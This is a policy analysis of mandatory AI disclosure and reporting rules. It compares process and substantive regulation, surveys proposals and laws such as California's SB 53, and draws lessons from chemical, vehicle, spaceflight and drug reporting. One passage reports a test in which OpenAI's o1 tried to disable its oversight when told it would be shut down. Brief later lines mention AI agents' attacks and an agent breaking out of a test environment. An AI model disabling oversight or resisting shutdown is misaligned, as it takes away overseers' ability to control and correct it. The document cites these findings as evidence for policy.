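The claim that regulating to obtain evidence costs little depends on the difference between substantive rules on what developers may do and process rules on how they work. Casper and his co-authors illustrated the difference with food regulation, where a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accepted that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but thought it was a reason to adopt process rules.

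A regulator needs evidence of harm to ban a food ingredient, but can require a label with only good reason to think that buyers should know what they are eating. Similarly, American securities law requires companies to disclose their finances, but the government doesn't decide whether their shares are a good buy. The law firm Akerman compared this to Illinois's SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks without giving the state power to declare a model good or bad.

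Some rules are harder to classify. One test is whether the state could still block a model after its developer had completed every required step honestly and on time. If it could, the rule is substantive in effect, whatever the law calls it.

A mandatory audit is a process rule if the auditor only has to publish the findings, because the developer can still release the model whatever the auditor finds. If the model has to pass the audit before release, someone must set a pass mark, which requires much the same knowledge of the danger as a ban. An audit of whether a company followed its own safety plan is a mixed case. The company can pass by following the plan, but if the auditor can also reject the plan as inadequate, the auditor is deciding how much risk is acceptable.

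A licence conditional on reporting can be a disclosure rule or a substantive one. It is a form of registration if the agency must grant it once it has a complete report, and a substantive rule if the agency can refuse it because of what the report reveals. Delay can blur the difference, because an agency that takes six months to confirm that a report is complete has in effect banned the model for six months.

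### What their proposals would reveal

Casper and his co-authors listed 15 measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which AI risks are serious. They can be grouped by what each would reveal:

| What people would learn | Measures |
|---|---|
| Which systems exist and how large they are | Registration of models, including unreleased ones; basic facts about each model and its intended behaviour; records of computing power |
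| How dangerous the systems are | Government institutes that test models; developers' own risk assessments; independent risk assessments |
| How developers protect against the dangers | Plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security measures; shutdown procedures |
| What happens when people use the systems | Regular monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether developers' accounts are true and their precautions adequate | Access to the documents, with sensitive parts removed for the public; power for courts to compare rival developers' documents; whistleblower protection |

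The measures on the list would provide more documents than evidence of trends. Only the monitoring reports are explicitly periodic, and they cover how people use a system and what effects it has, not what it can do. A government could adopt all 15 measures and receive a different kind of risk assessment from each developer every year. It would know far more than before but might still be unable to track changes over time.

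Labelling also fits poorly with the claim that every measure is process regulation, since a developer has to change what its system produces.

The emphasis on documents has a purpose, however, because companies have legal reasons not to write dangers down, and a voluntary system leaves those reasons in place. If the law requires a written risk assessment, leaving it out is illegal, so a company's lawyers have to advise writing one. If courts can compare the document with those of rival developers, a company that tested carelessly will look worse than one that tested well. Casper and his co-authors hoped that this would make developers compete on safety.

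Governments could have done much more. When the three researchers compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures and partly adopted five. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments. American states have since passed several disclosure laws.

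### How far the two camps came to agree

Newsom had asked experts for guardrails based on an "empirical trajectory analysis". In the experts' June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues accepted as evidence measured trends and past harms, but also historical comparisons, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a system fail. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode.

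Bommasani and colleagues' definition of evidence includes results that a record of injuries would leave out. One test gave OpenAI's model o1 information indicating that it was under observation and would be shut down if it acted on its goal. The model tried to disable the oversight 5 percent of the time. Although nobody was hurt, Bommasani and colleagues treated this as evidence of a possible future problem, while noting that such results probably showed no immediate danger.

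Under a "trust but verify" approach, the state would require developers to publish information, since they know the most about their own systems. It would also protect whistleblowers and outside researchers so that others can check the developers' claims. Many developers' terms of service forbid the kind of testing that reveals dangerous flaws, and researchers who do it anyway risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who do such testing in good faith.

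The report did not endorse any bill, but *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, described SB 53 as building on the report's recommendations.

The seventeen academics who had asked for a high evidentiary standard moved in the same direction. In 2024 they had set four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint of policy responses. Casper and his co-authors objected that the milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met, and that existing work arguably met them already. The academics were more definite in their July 2025 *Science* paper, which recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. They recommended incentives for testing before release, whereas Casper and his co-authors would have allowed governments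 to require it.

Agreement also crossed the divide over SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about the bill and still did. Sixteen days after the veto, they published a joint proposal in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted developers to:

- tell the public when a model under development first reaches a major new capability;
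- publish the goals and principles they train models to follow;
- publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model won't cause a catastrophe;
- accept whistleblower protections based on those in SB 1047.

The proposal to announce new capabilities would provide the most missing evidence about where AI is heading, because outsiders can't test models they don't know exist. It also addresses developers' usual objection, since a lab would disclose only that it had reached a capability, not how, and a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the lab. The safety cases would need no official approval, so all the proposals are process rules.

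Ball later developed the idea with Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), where they wrote that reducing uncertainty about frontier risks is arguably the main task of regulation for now.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict early limits on AI but support required transparency. They wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years. The two groups differ greatly over how fast AI will change the world, but they agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should regularly evaluate developers' systems.

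At least one developer, Anthropic, supports mandatory disclosure. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it argued that required disclosures could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. It also said that a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they now make voluntarily.

This agreement is impressive, but it exists partly because the proposals require little. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills through June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A law that requires only what companies already do has some value because it will preserve existing evidence, but it will produce little new evidence.

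### Cost and smaller developers

Reporting takes staff time that a company could spend on its products. Casper and his co-authors replied that this burden is generally far lighter than that of substantive rules. They also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed publicly to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

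This reply works for large labs but not for a start-up that has made no such commitments. Reporting costs are partly fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 5 percent of revenue at a company with $100 million in revenue and 0.05 percent at one with $10 billion.

The usual solution is to exempt smaller companies. Anthropic suggested covering only developers with around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems. With so few companies covered, the total cost of compliance should be small compared with what those companies spend on AI.

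Reporting rules that require only information companies already have are the cheapest, but they also reveal the least. A new independent test of an unreleased model would cost more than a copy of an existing safety plan, but lawmakers would probably learn more from it. Supporters of reporting therefore can't assume that the most valuable evidence will cost as little as existing documents.

### From reporting to control

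Some opponents fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors accepted that regulation and liability can expand beyond their original scope, but replied that reports lead to stricter rules only if they persuade policymakers that such rules are needed. They thought it would be very hard to argue that a democratic society should be protected from information about what it consumes.

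This argument is a good reply to anyone who says they are waiting for evidence. If no possible finding would lead them to accept a strict rule, they aren't really waiting for evidence. Reports can also weaken the case for strict rules, for example by showing that a feared ability hasn't appeared or that existing safeguards work well.

But a reporting rule can also expand without supporting evidence. Once an agency has a register of models, staff to run it and the power to punish late filings, legislators can turn registration into licensing with a short amendment. They may do so after a frightening news story, whatever the reports contain.

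California has taken some steps along this path, from its 2025 disclosure law to Newsom's 2026 proposals for compulsory testing and shutdown orders. But those proposals followed the summer's attacks by developers' AI agents, so they may be a response to evidence rather than a case of an agency expanding for its own sake. Legislators can make the two easier to tell apart by stating in advance what finding would justify a stricter rule.

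### Measuring the wrong thing

A reporting rule can cover the wrong companies or require the wrong information. Ball and Ramakrishnan explained why training compute is becoming harder to use as a threshold. When lawmakers first chose it, most experts assumed that about 99 percent of a model's training compute went into pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the share for later stages at 10 to 20 percent. Developers can also use one model to write training data for another, restart failed training runs, or let a model keep learning after release. Lawmakers have to specify which of these operations count, and different states could make different choices.

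Casper and his co-authors conceded that compute is a poor measure of risk but thought this mattered little for process rules, because a company wrongly covered by a threshold only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. That is a fair answer for systems the rule covers by mistake, but not for those it misses. Officials receive no report on a dangerous model below the threshold and may not realise that anything is missing.

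Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. That avoids the problem of counting operations and captures what a company does before it has a finished model. But it could miss a small company with an efficient method. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues warned against thresholds based on general features of a company, giving DeepSeek as an example. They also warned that such thresholds might catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending avoids that problem.

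A disclosure law can do more damage by requiring the wrong measurements than by covering the wrong companies. If a law had required the harmlessness tests that Ren and colleagues examined, developers might have reported steady progress on safety when they had mainly made their models more capable. They would also have had a reason to train their models to score well on those tests. Requiring several different measures, with a description of how the developer ran each test, is therefore safer than relying on a single official score.

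### False assurance

Critics of disclosure use the term "transparency washing" for publishing information instead of making real improvements. A company might issue a long safety report that reassures the public but leaves out the most important test. Bommasani and colleagues replied that public disclosure lets journalists, academics and campaigners look for gaps. They also recommended deciding in advance how officials would analyse the information and act on it.

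In the worked example in the previous section, reports that missed severe AI half the time removed most of the advantage of requiring them. More generally, if reports miss it with probability *w* and lawmakers believe them, the cost of waiting with reporting is

6.9 + 5.6*w*

This exceeds the cost of plain waiting, 10.6, only when the reports miss the danger more than about two-thirds of the time. A false report does harm when it keeps lawmakers from learning the truth or taking a precaution, as they might otherwise have done. If nobody believes the report, it only wastes the money spent on it.

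A duty to disclose test results might also deter some developers from running rigorous tests, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They suggested legal safe harbors so that companies wouldn't increase their liability by reporting, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

Their proposed safe harbor is in tension with the proposal from Casper and his co-authors to let courts compare developers' documents. Companies may write more honestly if nobody can use their reports in court, but the threat of a lawsuit also gives them a reason to be careful. A narrower safe harbor could protect the report but not the conduct it describes. Someone injured by a reckless release could still sue and prove the recklessness by other means, and the company would gain nothing by hiding the incident from the regulator.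 The law would also have to require the important tests, or a company could avoid bad results by not testing.

### Trade and security secrets

Disclosure could let rivals copy a developer's methods and criminals exploit its weak safeguards. Kolt and colleagues proposed that only the government learn how a developer builds its models. Government, outside experts and other developers would all learn about risks, incidents and safeguards, but a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. An incident report could describe what went wrong without revealing the model's design.

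Bommasani and colleagues added that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. For a specific security flaw, they recommended warning the companies that can fix it before telling the public.

These answers help, but the government must also protect what it receives. The California report itself mentions hacks that exposed millions of security clearances. An agency holding the secrets of every frontier developer would be an attractive target for hackers, so it should collect no more than it needs and should not store model weights.

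Auditors may be able to check a system without taking a copy. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens complained on the website of the auditing organisation AVERI that audit rules require security but give little guidance on how to achieve it. She recommended secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where auditors can examine sensitive material under agreed limits. An enclave could let an auditor confirm a test result without learning how the developer trained the model.

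Secrecy has a downside too, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment showed. A law could make companies justify each redaction to an official who has read the full text. Companies could still protect real secrets but would find it harder to hide embarrassing results.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies as well as people. Courts are more lenient when a government requires a business to disclose facts about what it sells. Under a test from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, courts are more likely to uphold such a rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and disclosing it isn't unduly burdensome.

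Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) recounts that xAI sued in late 2025 on First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendment grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported in March that the court had concluded the law probably didn't violate the First Amendment.

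The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A brief in the appeal, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argued that the disclosures are commercial speech and that the *Zauderer* test should apply. xAI wanted to confine that test to rules against deceptive advertising or speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that xAI's arguments would call into question SB 53 and New York's similar law, along with many financial, environmental and health disclosures.

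Even if xAI loses, some reporting duties will be more likely than others to survive in court. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California probably couldn't require online companies to write reports on how their services might harm children, because the reports called for opinions about a contested subject. The next month it ruled similarly on a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

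The amount of compute a company used and the date of an incident are facts, but an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is partly an opinion. Requirements to disclose the documents most useful for judging risk may therefore be the hardest to defend in court. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by asking for test results and methods, and by letting developers describe their safety policies in their own words.

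Labels on AI-generated content face a different objection, because they affect what users say as well as what developers disclose. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) argued that requiring labels or disclaimers on lawful AI-generated expression forces people to act as mouthpieces for the government. Labelling is also among the least useful of the 15 listed measures for judging catastrophic risk, so supporters of evidence-gathering could drop it without losing much evidence about that risk.

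### Agencies that can't use the reports

Reports are useless if nobody who reads them can understand or act on them. Kolt and colleagues said that a government body that receives reports needs good information security, technical skill, independence, and the legal power and resources to respond. Few agencies have all of these for frontier AI. Some commenters on the draft California report doubted that the state could meaningfully oversee the technology.

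Handling mandatory reports can be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cited an estimate that the US federal cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though they thought the benefits probably far exceeded this cost. AI reporting would cost less, because the cyber rules would cover hundreds of thousands of organisations, whereas the United States has only a handful of frontier developers.

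A smaller system still needs money and expert staff. The draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Such a budget would make a reporting duty much more useful, because staff could question a doubtful result or repeat the test themselves.

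Bommasani and colleagues also recommended starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident and widening it as officials learn. A broad definition could bury a serious warning among thousands of minor complaints. Publishing as much as possible would let outsiders help read the reports, but the agency would still have to read the confidential ones, which only the government can see.

### Is the downside negligible?

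Casper and his co-authors argued most strongly that the burden of regulation would be small when they discussed requiring companies to register large models. At worst, they said, some companies would do more paperwork than regulators had intended, a risk they called "practically negligible" compared with the many large risks from AI.

The claim is probably right for simple registration, but it doesn't extend to all process regulation. A form that records a model's name, size and developer reveals few secrets and offers little reassurance that could mislead anyone. But an independent audit can be expensive and expose secrets. A published risk assessment can mislead the public, and a requirement to publish one can lose in court.

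They are also wrong to compare a rule's cost with the total danger from AI, since that test would justify any low-cost reporting form, even one that nobody read. The cost should be compared with how much the rule improves later decisions. In the worked example, reporting was well worth its cost because it made lawmakers much more likely to learn the truth in time. If it had raised that chance by only 5 percentage points, the information would have been worth 0.05 × 7 = 0.35, less than the rule's cost of 0.5.

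The objections don't refute the weaker claim that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones and are easier to correct. That claim is enough to show that lawmakers should demand less proof of danger before requiring a report than before imposing a ban. They should still ask what each reporting duty would reveal, who would use the information and whether a cheaper duty would work as well.

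### Rules that can be corrected

Legislators can limit the damage from a badly aimed reporting rule by making it easy to change. Thresholds based on revenue or spending protect small companies, but the rule also needs a way to cover a small developer with a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the European AI Act lets regulators consider other signs of a model's importance, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, and lets a scientific panel alert them to a risky model below the compute threshold.

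They also advised giving officials a way to replace a measure, since raising or lowering a compute threshold won't help if compute no longer indicates danger. The legislature can set the purpose and outer limits of the reporting duty and let an agency update the technical definitions within them. This is faster than passing a new law each time, and the limits keep the agency from turning the reporting duty into a licensing requirement. Legislatures can also make some changes themselves. California, for example, has amended its data breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

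A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, protects against lock-in, but it can also end a series of measurements just as it becomes useful. Three years of annual reports would give lawmakers only three data points. At their recent pace, METR's time horizons would grow about tenfold between reports. Quarterly reports would give 12 data points, with the horizons growing about 1.8-fold between them, so lawmakers would notice a change of pace much sooner.

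Legislators could therefore make the general duty to report permanent and let individual questions expire unless officials can show that someone has used the answers. When officials replace a measure, they could require developers to report results under both the old and new measures for a year. Otherwise nobody will know whether a jump in the results came from the models or from the change in method.

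## What happened when other industries were made to report

Governments have often made companies supply evidence about new products, so we can check the claims made for reporting rules against what happened. Bommasani and colleagues drew on this history in their advice to California, but warned that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel. Chemical regulation is the closest match to the problem in Newsom's veto, because for forty years American law made it hard for a regulator to demand safety tests unless it already had the kind of evidence those tests would have provided.

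### Chemicals: evidence of danger before a test for danger

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gather information on industrial chemicals and restrict the dangerous ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without testing them.

Before the EPA could order a test, it had to find either that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It also had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. The agency had little data on toxicity or exposure, so it struggled to make the findings it needed to order tests. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits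 federal agencies for Congress, the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3 percent. It had used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five substances or groups of substances, most recently in 1990.

In 1998, the EPA looked for six basic kinds of safety data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in very large amounts. It found all six for only 7 percent of the chemicals and none for 43 percent.

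The law also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals. A company generally had no duty to test a chemical, but if it learned that the chemical posed a substantial risk, it had to tell the EPA immediately. Running a test could therefore create a legal obligation that the company didn't have before.

The EPA did better with new chemicals. Companies had to notify it 90 days before they started production, and although they rarely included test results, the EPA could restrict a suspect chemical until it had enough data to judge the risk. By 2005 its reviews had led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, about 11 percent. Companies withdrew over 1,600 of these themselves, often because they doubted that sales would cover the cost of the tests the EPA wanted. The policy may therefore have kept some safe and useful chemicals off the market. But delay now hurt the company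 instead of the regulator, which gave the company a reason to produce the evidence.

The EPA also got more data through voluntary requests than it had through orders. In 1998 it started a voluntary programme in which companies provided basic data on about 2,800 widely used chemicals. Supporters of voluntary disclosure can fairly cite this programme, but companies had not agreed to provide testing for 300 of the chemicals on the original list. Seven years after the programme began, the EPA still had not settled how to decide which of the rest to examine first.

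The agency had long had trouble using the information it received. GAO's *Toxic Substances* found that by 1991 the agency had obtained test results for 22 chemicals and assessed 13. The agency concluded that three were dangerous but took no regulatory action, because it didn't think the risk was significant or unreasonable. It had no established criteria for making that judgment. Newsom likewise demanded a trajectory analysis without saying in advance what finding would be enough.

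Congress rewrote the law in the *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016). The EPA can now require tests by order, including to fill gaps in a risk evaluation, which is much quicker than making a formal rule. A summary of the Senate's version, *Summary of Changes as of Senate Passage of H R 2576*, described the old requirement as a "Catch-22". The EPA first used the new power on the pigment Violet 29, and Chemical Processing's *TSA Chemical Review* reported that the results led the agency to change how it assessed the pigment's health effects.

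Supporters of the reform had hoped for this, but it hasn't happened often. The EPA used its power to order testing for only the second time in January 2021, on nine chemicals, and Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) noted that the agency had issued no test orders since October 2024. The EPA had also agreed in court to finish 11 risk evaluations in 2026, and had finished one by the end of June.

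Restricting a chemical is still hard even when regulators have evidence. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's limits on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reported that the court found legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence. The 2016 reform made it easier for the EPA to demand tests, but the agency must still persuade judges that the results justify a restriction.

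### Europe's "no data, no market"

The European Union made companies responsible for providing safety data on chemicals. Under REACH, a law that took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data. Larger quantities require more data. Under the law's "no data, no market" principle, companies can't sell a substance in the EU if they haven't registered it as required.

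By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in May 2018, companies had filed almost 90,000 registrations covering about 21,500 substances, over a hundred times the number of existing chemicals for which the EPA had required tests by 2005. The comparison overstates REACH's advantage, because companies can register a substance without a new test by reusing old results or inferring its effects from those of similar substances.

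The European Commission's 2018 review estimated that registration for the first two deadlines, in 2010 and 2013, cost roughly €2.5 billion. The quality of the files was a bigger problem. The European Chemicals Agency originally had to check only 5 percent of them in detail, and in 2018 roughly seven out of ten of the files it checked lacked important information. It picked files that looked doubtful, so the typical file was probably better. Still, companies had learned that an incomplete file could keep a product on the market for years, and in 2020 the EU raised the share that the agency must check to 20 percent.

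REACH includes separate powers to ban substances, but its registration requirement is a process rule, since a company that files complete and honest data may sell its product whatever the data show. The penalty for breaking this rule is unusually strong, which explains much of the difference from the American law.

Safety tests are harder to require for AI models than for chemicals. A chemical never changes, so a good toxicity test from 1990 is still useful today, and countries have agreed on how to run the basic tests. Developers replace AI models within months, and nobody has agreed on which tests show that a model is safe. An AI version of REACH's "no data, no market" rule would produce many files about frontier models without improving the tests in them.

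### Automated driving: crashes without mileage

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, avoided the EPA's difficulty because it already had the power to demand reports from anyone in the industry. It could ask about automated cars' crashes without first showing that the cars were dangerous. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

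The order covers automated driving systems, which drive without a human's help in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays alert. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. At first, they had one day to report the worst crashes.

In the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. These counts don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than most of its rivals. Its cars also sent crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often heard about a crash only if the owner complained. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data. An AI developer that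 monitors its agents closely would look bad for the same reason if regulators compared raw incident counts.

The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in one million. The first has four times as many crashes, but the second has five times as many per mile. A reader who sees only the crash counts will wrongly conclude that the first company has the worse record.

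The reports have been more useful for finding particular defects. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after receiving four reports of crashes in conditions such as glare and fog. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four crashes can't establish a rate, but they were enough to justify investigating whether the software could handle poor visibility.

The order has also exposed a company that withheld important facts about a crash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the car had recorded it on video. The company recalled 950 cars that November. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty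 for the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* recounted how the new administration relaxed the order, although in early 2025 some people had expected it to scrap the order. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect that June. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and they can leave out many of the minor crashes in which another vehicle hit theirs.

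The reporting burden is small. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated that about 110 companies would file some 9,600 reports a year and spend 19,208 hours on them, down from 31,319 hours under the previous version of the requirement. That averages about 175 hours a year per company, or roughly one month of one employee's time.

In the same document, NHTSA refused requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification. It said the order is an early-warning system for defects and was never meant to support fair comparisons between companies. It can ask for mileage when it investigates, and it argued that checking each report first would delay the warning. This reasoning is sensible for an agency looking for defects, but it is less helpful to a legislator who wants to know whether automated cars are getting safer, which is the equivalent of asking for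 evidence about where AI is heading. Mileage can be collected, since California already requires it, as Virginia's transport department pointed out in its comments (VDOT, 2026).

The definition of a crash leaves another gap in reporting. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. A car that blocks an ambulance may cause a patient's death without touching anything. The company then has no crash to report, so NHTSA had to learn about the pattern in other ways.

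Later that month, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). After five years and thousands of crash reports, the agency still needed a different kind of evidence to write a standard. Legislators may likewise find that incident reports aren't enough to work out what the next AI law should contain.

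Crashes are also much easier to notice than many harms from AI. A crash leaves a damaged car, often a police report and sometimes an injured person, so a company that hides one risks being found out. Someone who uses a model to help plan an attack may leave no sign that the developer would recognise. Minor crashes can also reveal the faults that cause fatal ones, but nobody yet knows how well small AI incidents predict catastrophes.

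### Private spaceflight: a learning period that kept growing

In 2004 Congress chose to delay passenger safety rules for private spaceflight, barring the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for eight years from making rules to protect people on board. This became known as the learning period. SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period* explained that Congress didn't want to stifle a new business and wanted to see enough flights to work out which rules were needed. In the meantime, passengers only had to confirm in writing that they understood the risks. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, and it could act on passenger safety in limited circumstances, such as after a death or serious injury.

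The flights came much later than Congress had expected. American companies didn't start carrying private passengers regularly until 2021, so there was almost nothing to learn from when the eight years ended in 2012. Congress extended the ban, and has done so several times since. In May 2024 it extended the ban by less than eight months, as SpaceNews (2024) reported, and that December it extended it to January 2028. If Congress doesn't extend it again, the learning period, originally set at eight years, will have lasted 23.

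The safety record of commercial human spaceflight looks good. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) found that no passenger had died on a commercial flight as of May 2025, although a crew member died in 2014 on a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. But a short record can't rule out a high risk, as the Challenger disaster showed. If 6 percent of flights were fatal, the chance of 50 safe flights in a row would be about 4.5 percent, so a run that long would only just make such a high risk look unlikely.

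People learned more from the official investigation of the 2014 accident than from letting time pass. With access to the wreckage, flight data and staff, investigators found that the co-pilot had unlocked the spacecraft's movable tail too early, and that its designers hadn't protected it against that single mistake. Other companies could then check their own designs for the same weakness.

Supporters of the learning period can say that the industry survived, no passenger died, and rules written in 2004 would probably have suited spacecraft that nobody built. This is a reasonable defence of delaying detailed standards, and nobody can show how the industry would have developed under them. It is a weaker defence of how Congress delayed them. Congress tied the ban's end to a date, although the ban's purpose depended on the number of flights. A ban lasting until, say, the hundredth passenger flight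 would have served that purpose better. The ban itself also didn't require anyone to collect evidence for future rules.

Even when the ban ends, passengers won't get new protections quickly. According to SpaceNews, the FAA has argued that the ban's end would only let it start a process lasting several years.

The draft federal AI bill from Obernolte and Trahan would also set an expiry date for its three-year freeze on state rules. The history of the learning period suggests that if the industry that benefits from a pause can keep asking for extensions, an expiry date is a weak guarantee that the pause will end.

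Space passengers are also a small group of volunteers who know they are taking a risk. Someone harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital hasn't agreed to any risk, so consent can't justify a similar delay in regulating frontier AI. People should at least learn about AI faster during a delay than they do about spaceflight, because hundreds of millions of people use AI every week and only a few dozen fly to space in a year.

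### Medicine: results that never arrive

Drug companies and universities produce far better evidence than carmakers or space companies because they run controlled trials, but for a long time they could choose which results to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues showed the effect of this selection in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), which compared medical journals with the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA sees the trials that companies run to win approval for a drug.

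The FDA had records of 74 antidepressant trials and judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and only three appeared as the FDA had judged them. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when the real figure was 51 percent. The published record was badly misleading even though every trial in it had taken place. The safety results that AI developers choose to publish could mislead people in the same way.

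Since 2007, American law has required the organisations behind many clinical trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing. Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, estimated that only 13 percent of trials completed between 2008 and 2012 met the deadline. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) studied 4,209 later trials in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* and found that 41 percent had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all. The two studies chose their trials differently, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

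The FDA could fine offenders more than $10,000 a day, but it had never fined anyone when DeVito and his colleagues did their study. Drug companies did better than universities, perhaps because they had staff whose job was to handle such requirements.

The law's most useful feature is that researchers must register a trial around the time it begins. Anyone can then list the trials whose results are overdue, which is how DeVito and his colleagues calculated that more than a third of the results due were missing. Nobody can do this for AI safety tests, because outsiders don't know which tests a developer has started. If developers had to register their main pre-release tests before running them, the public could at least see that a result was missing. Engineers may run thousands of small tests in a day, so the rule would have to be limited to a short list of formal ones.

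Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on reports of suspected side effects, and these reports miss most cases. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent. American drug companies must report the serious cases they hear about, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, who are usually the first to know.

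Such reports can still work well for unusual harms. In 1999, just 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in babies led American health officials to suspend use of a new rotavirus vaccine less than a year after its approval. Later studies put the risk at about one in 10,000. Doctors had noticed the link because the condition was distinctive and appeared soon after vaccination.

Reports are much worse at revealing an increase in something common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but a doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller when an older patient has a heart attack. Its maker, Merck, withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial in which patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for patients on a placebo.

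AI incident reports will probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is strange enough for people to notice and report. If AI doubled fraud of a familiar kind, each case would look ordinary to its victim, and officials would need data on total fraud to detect the increase.

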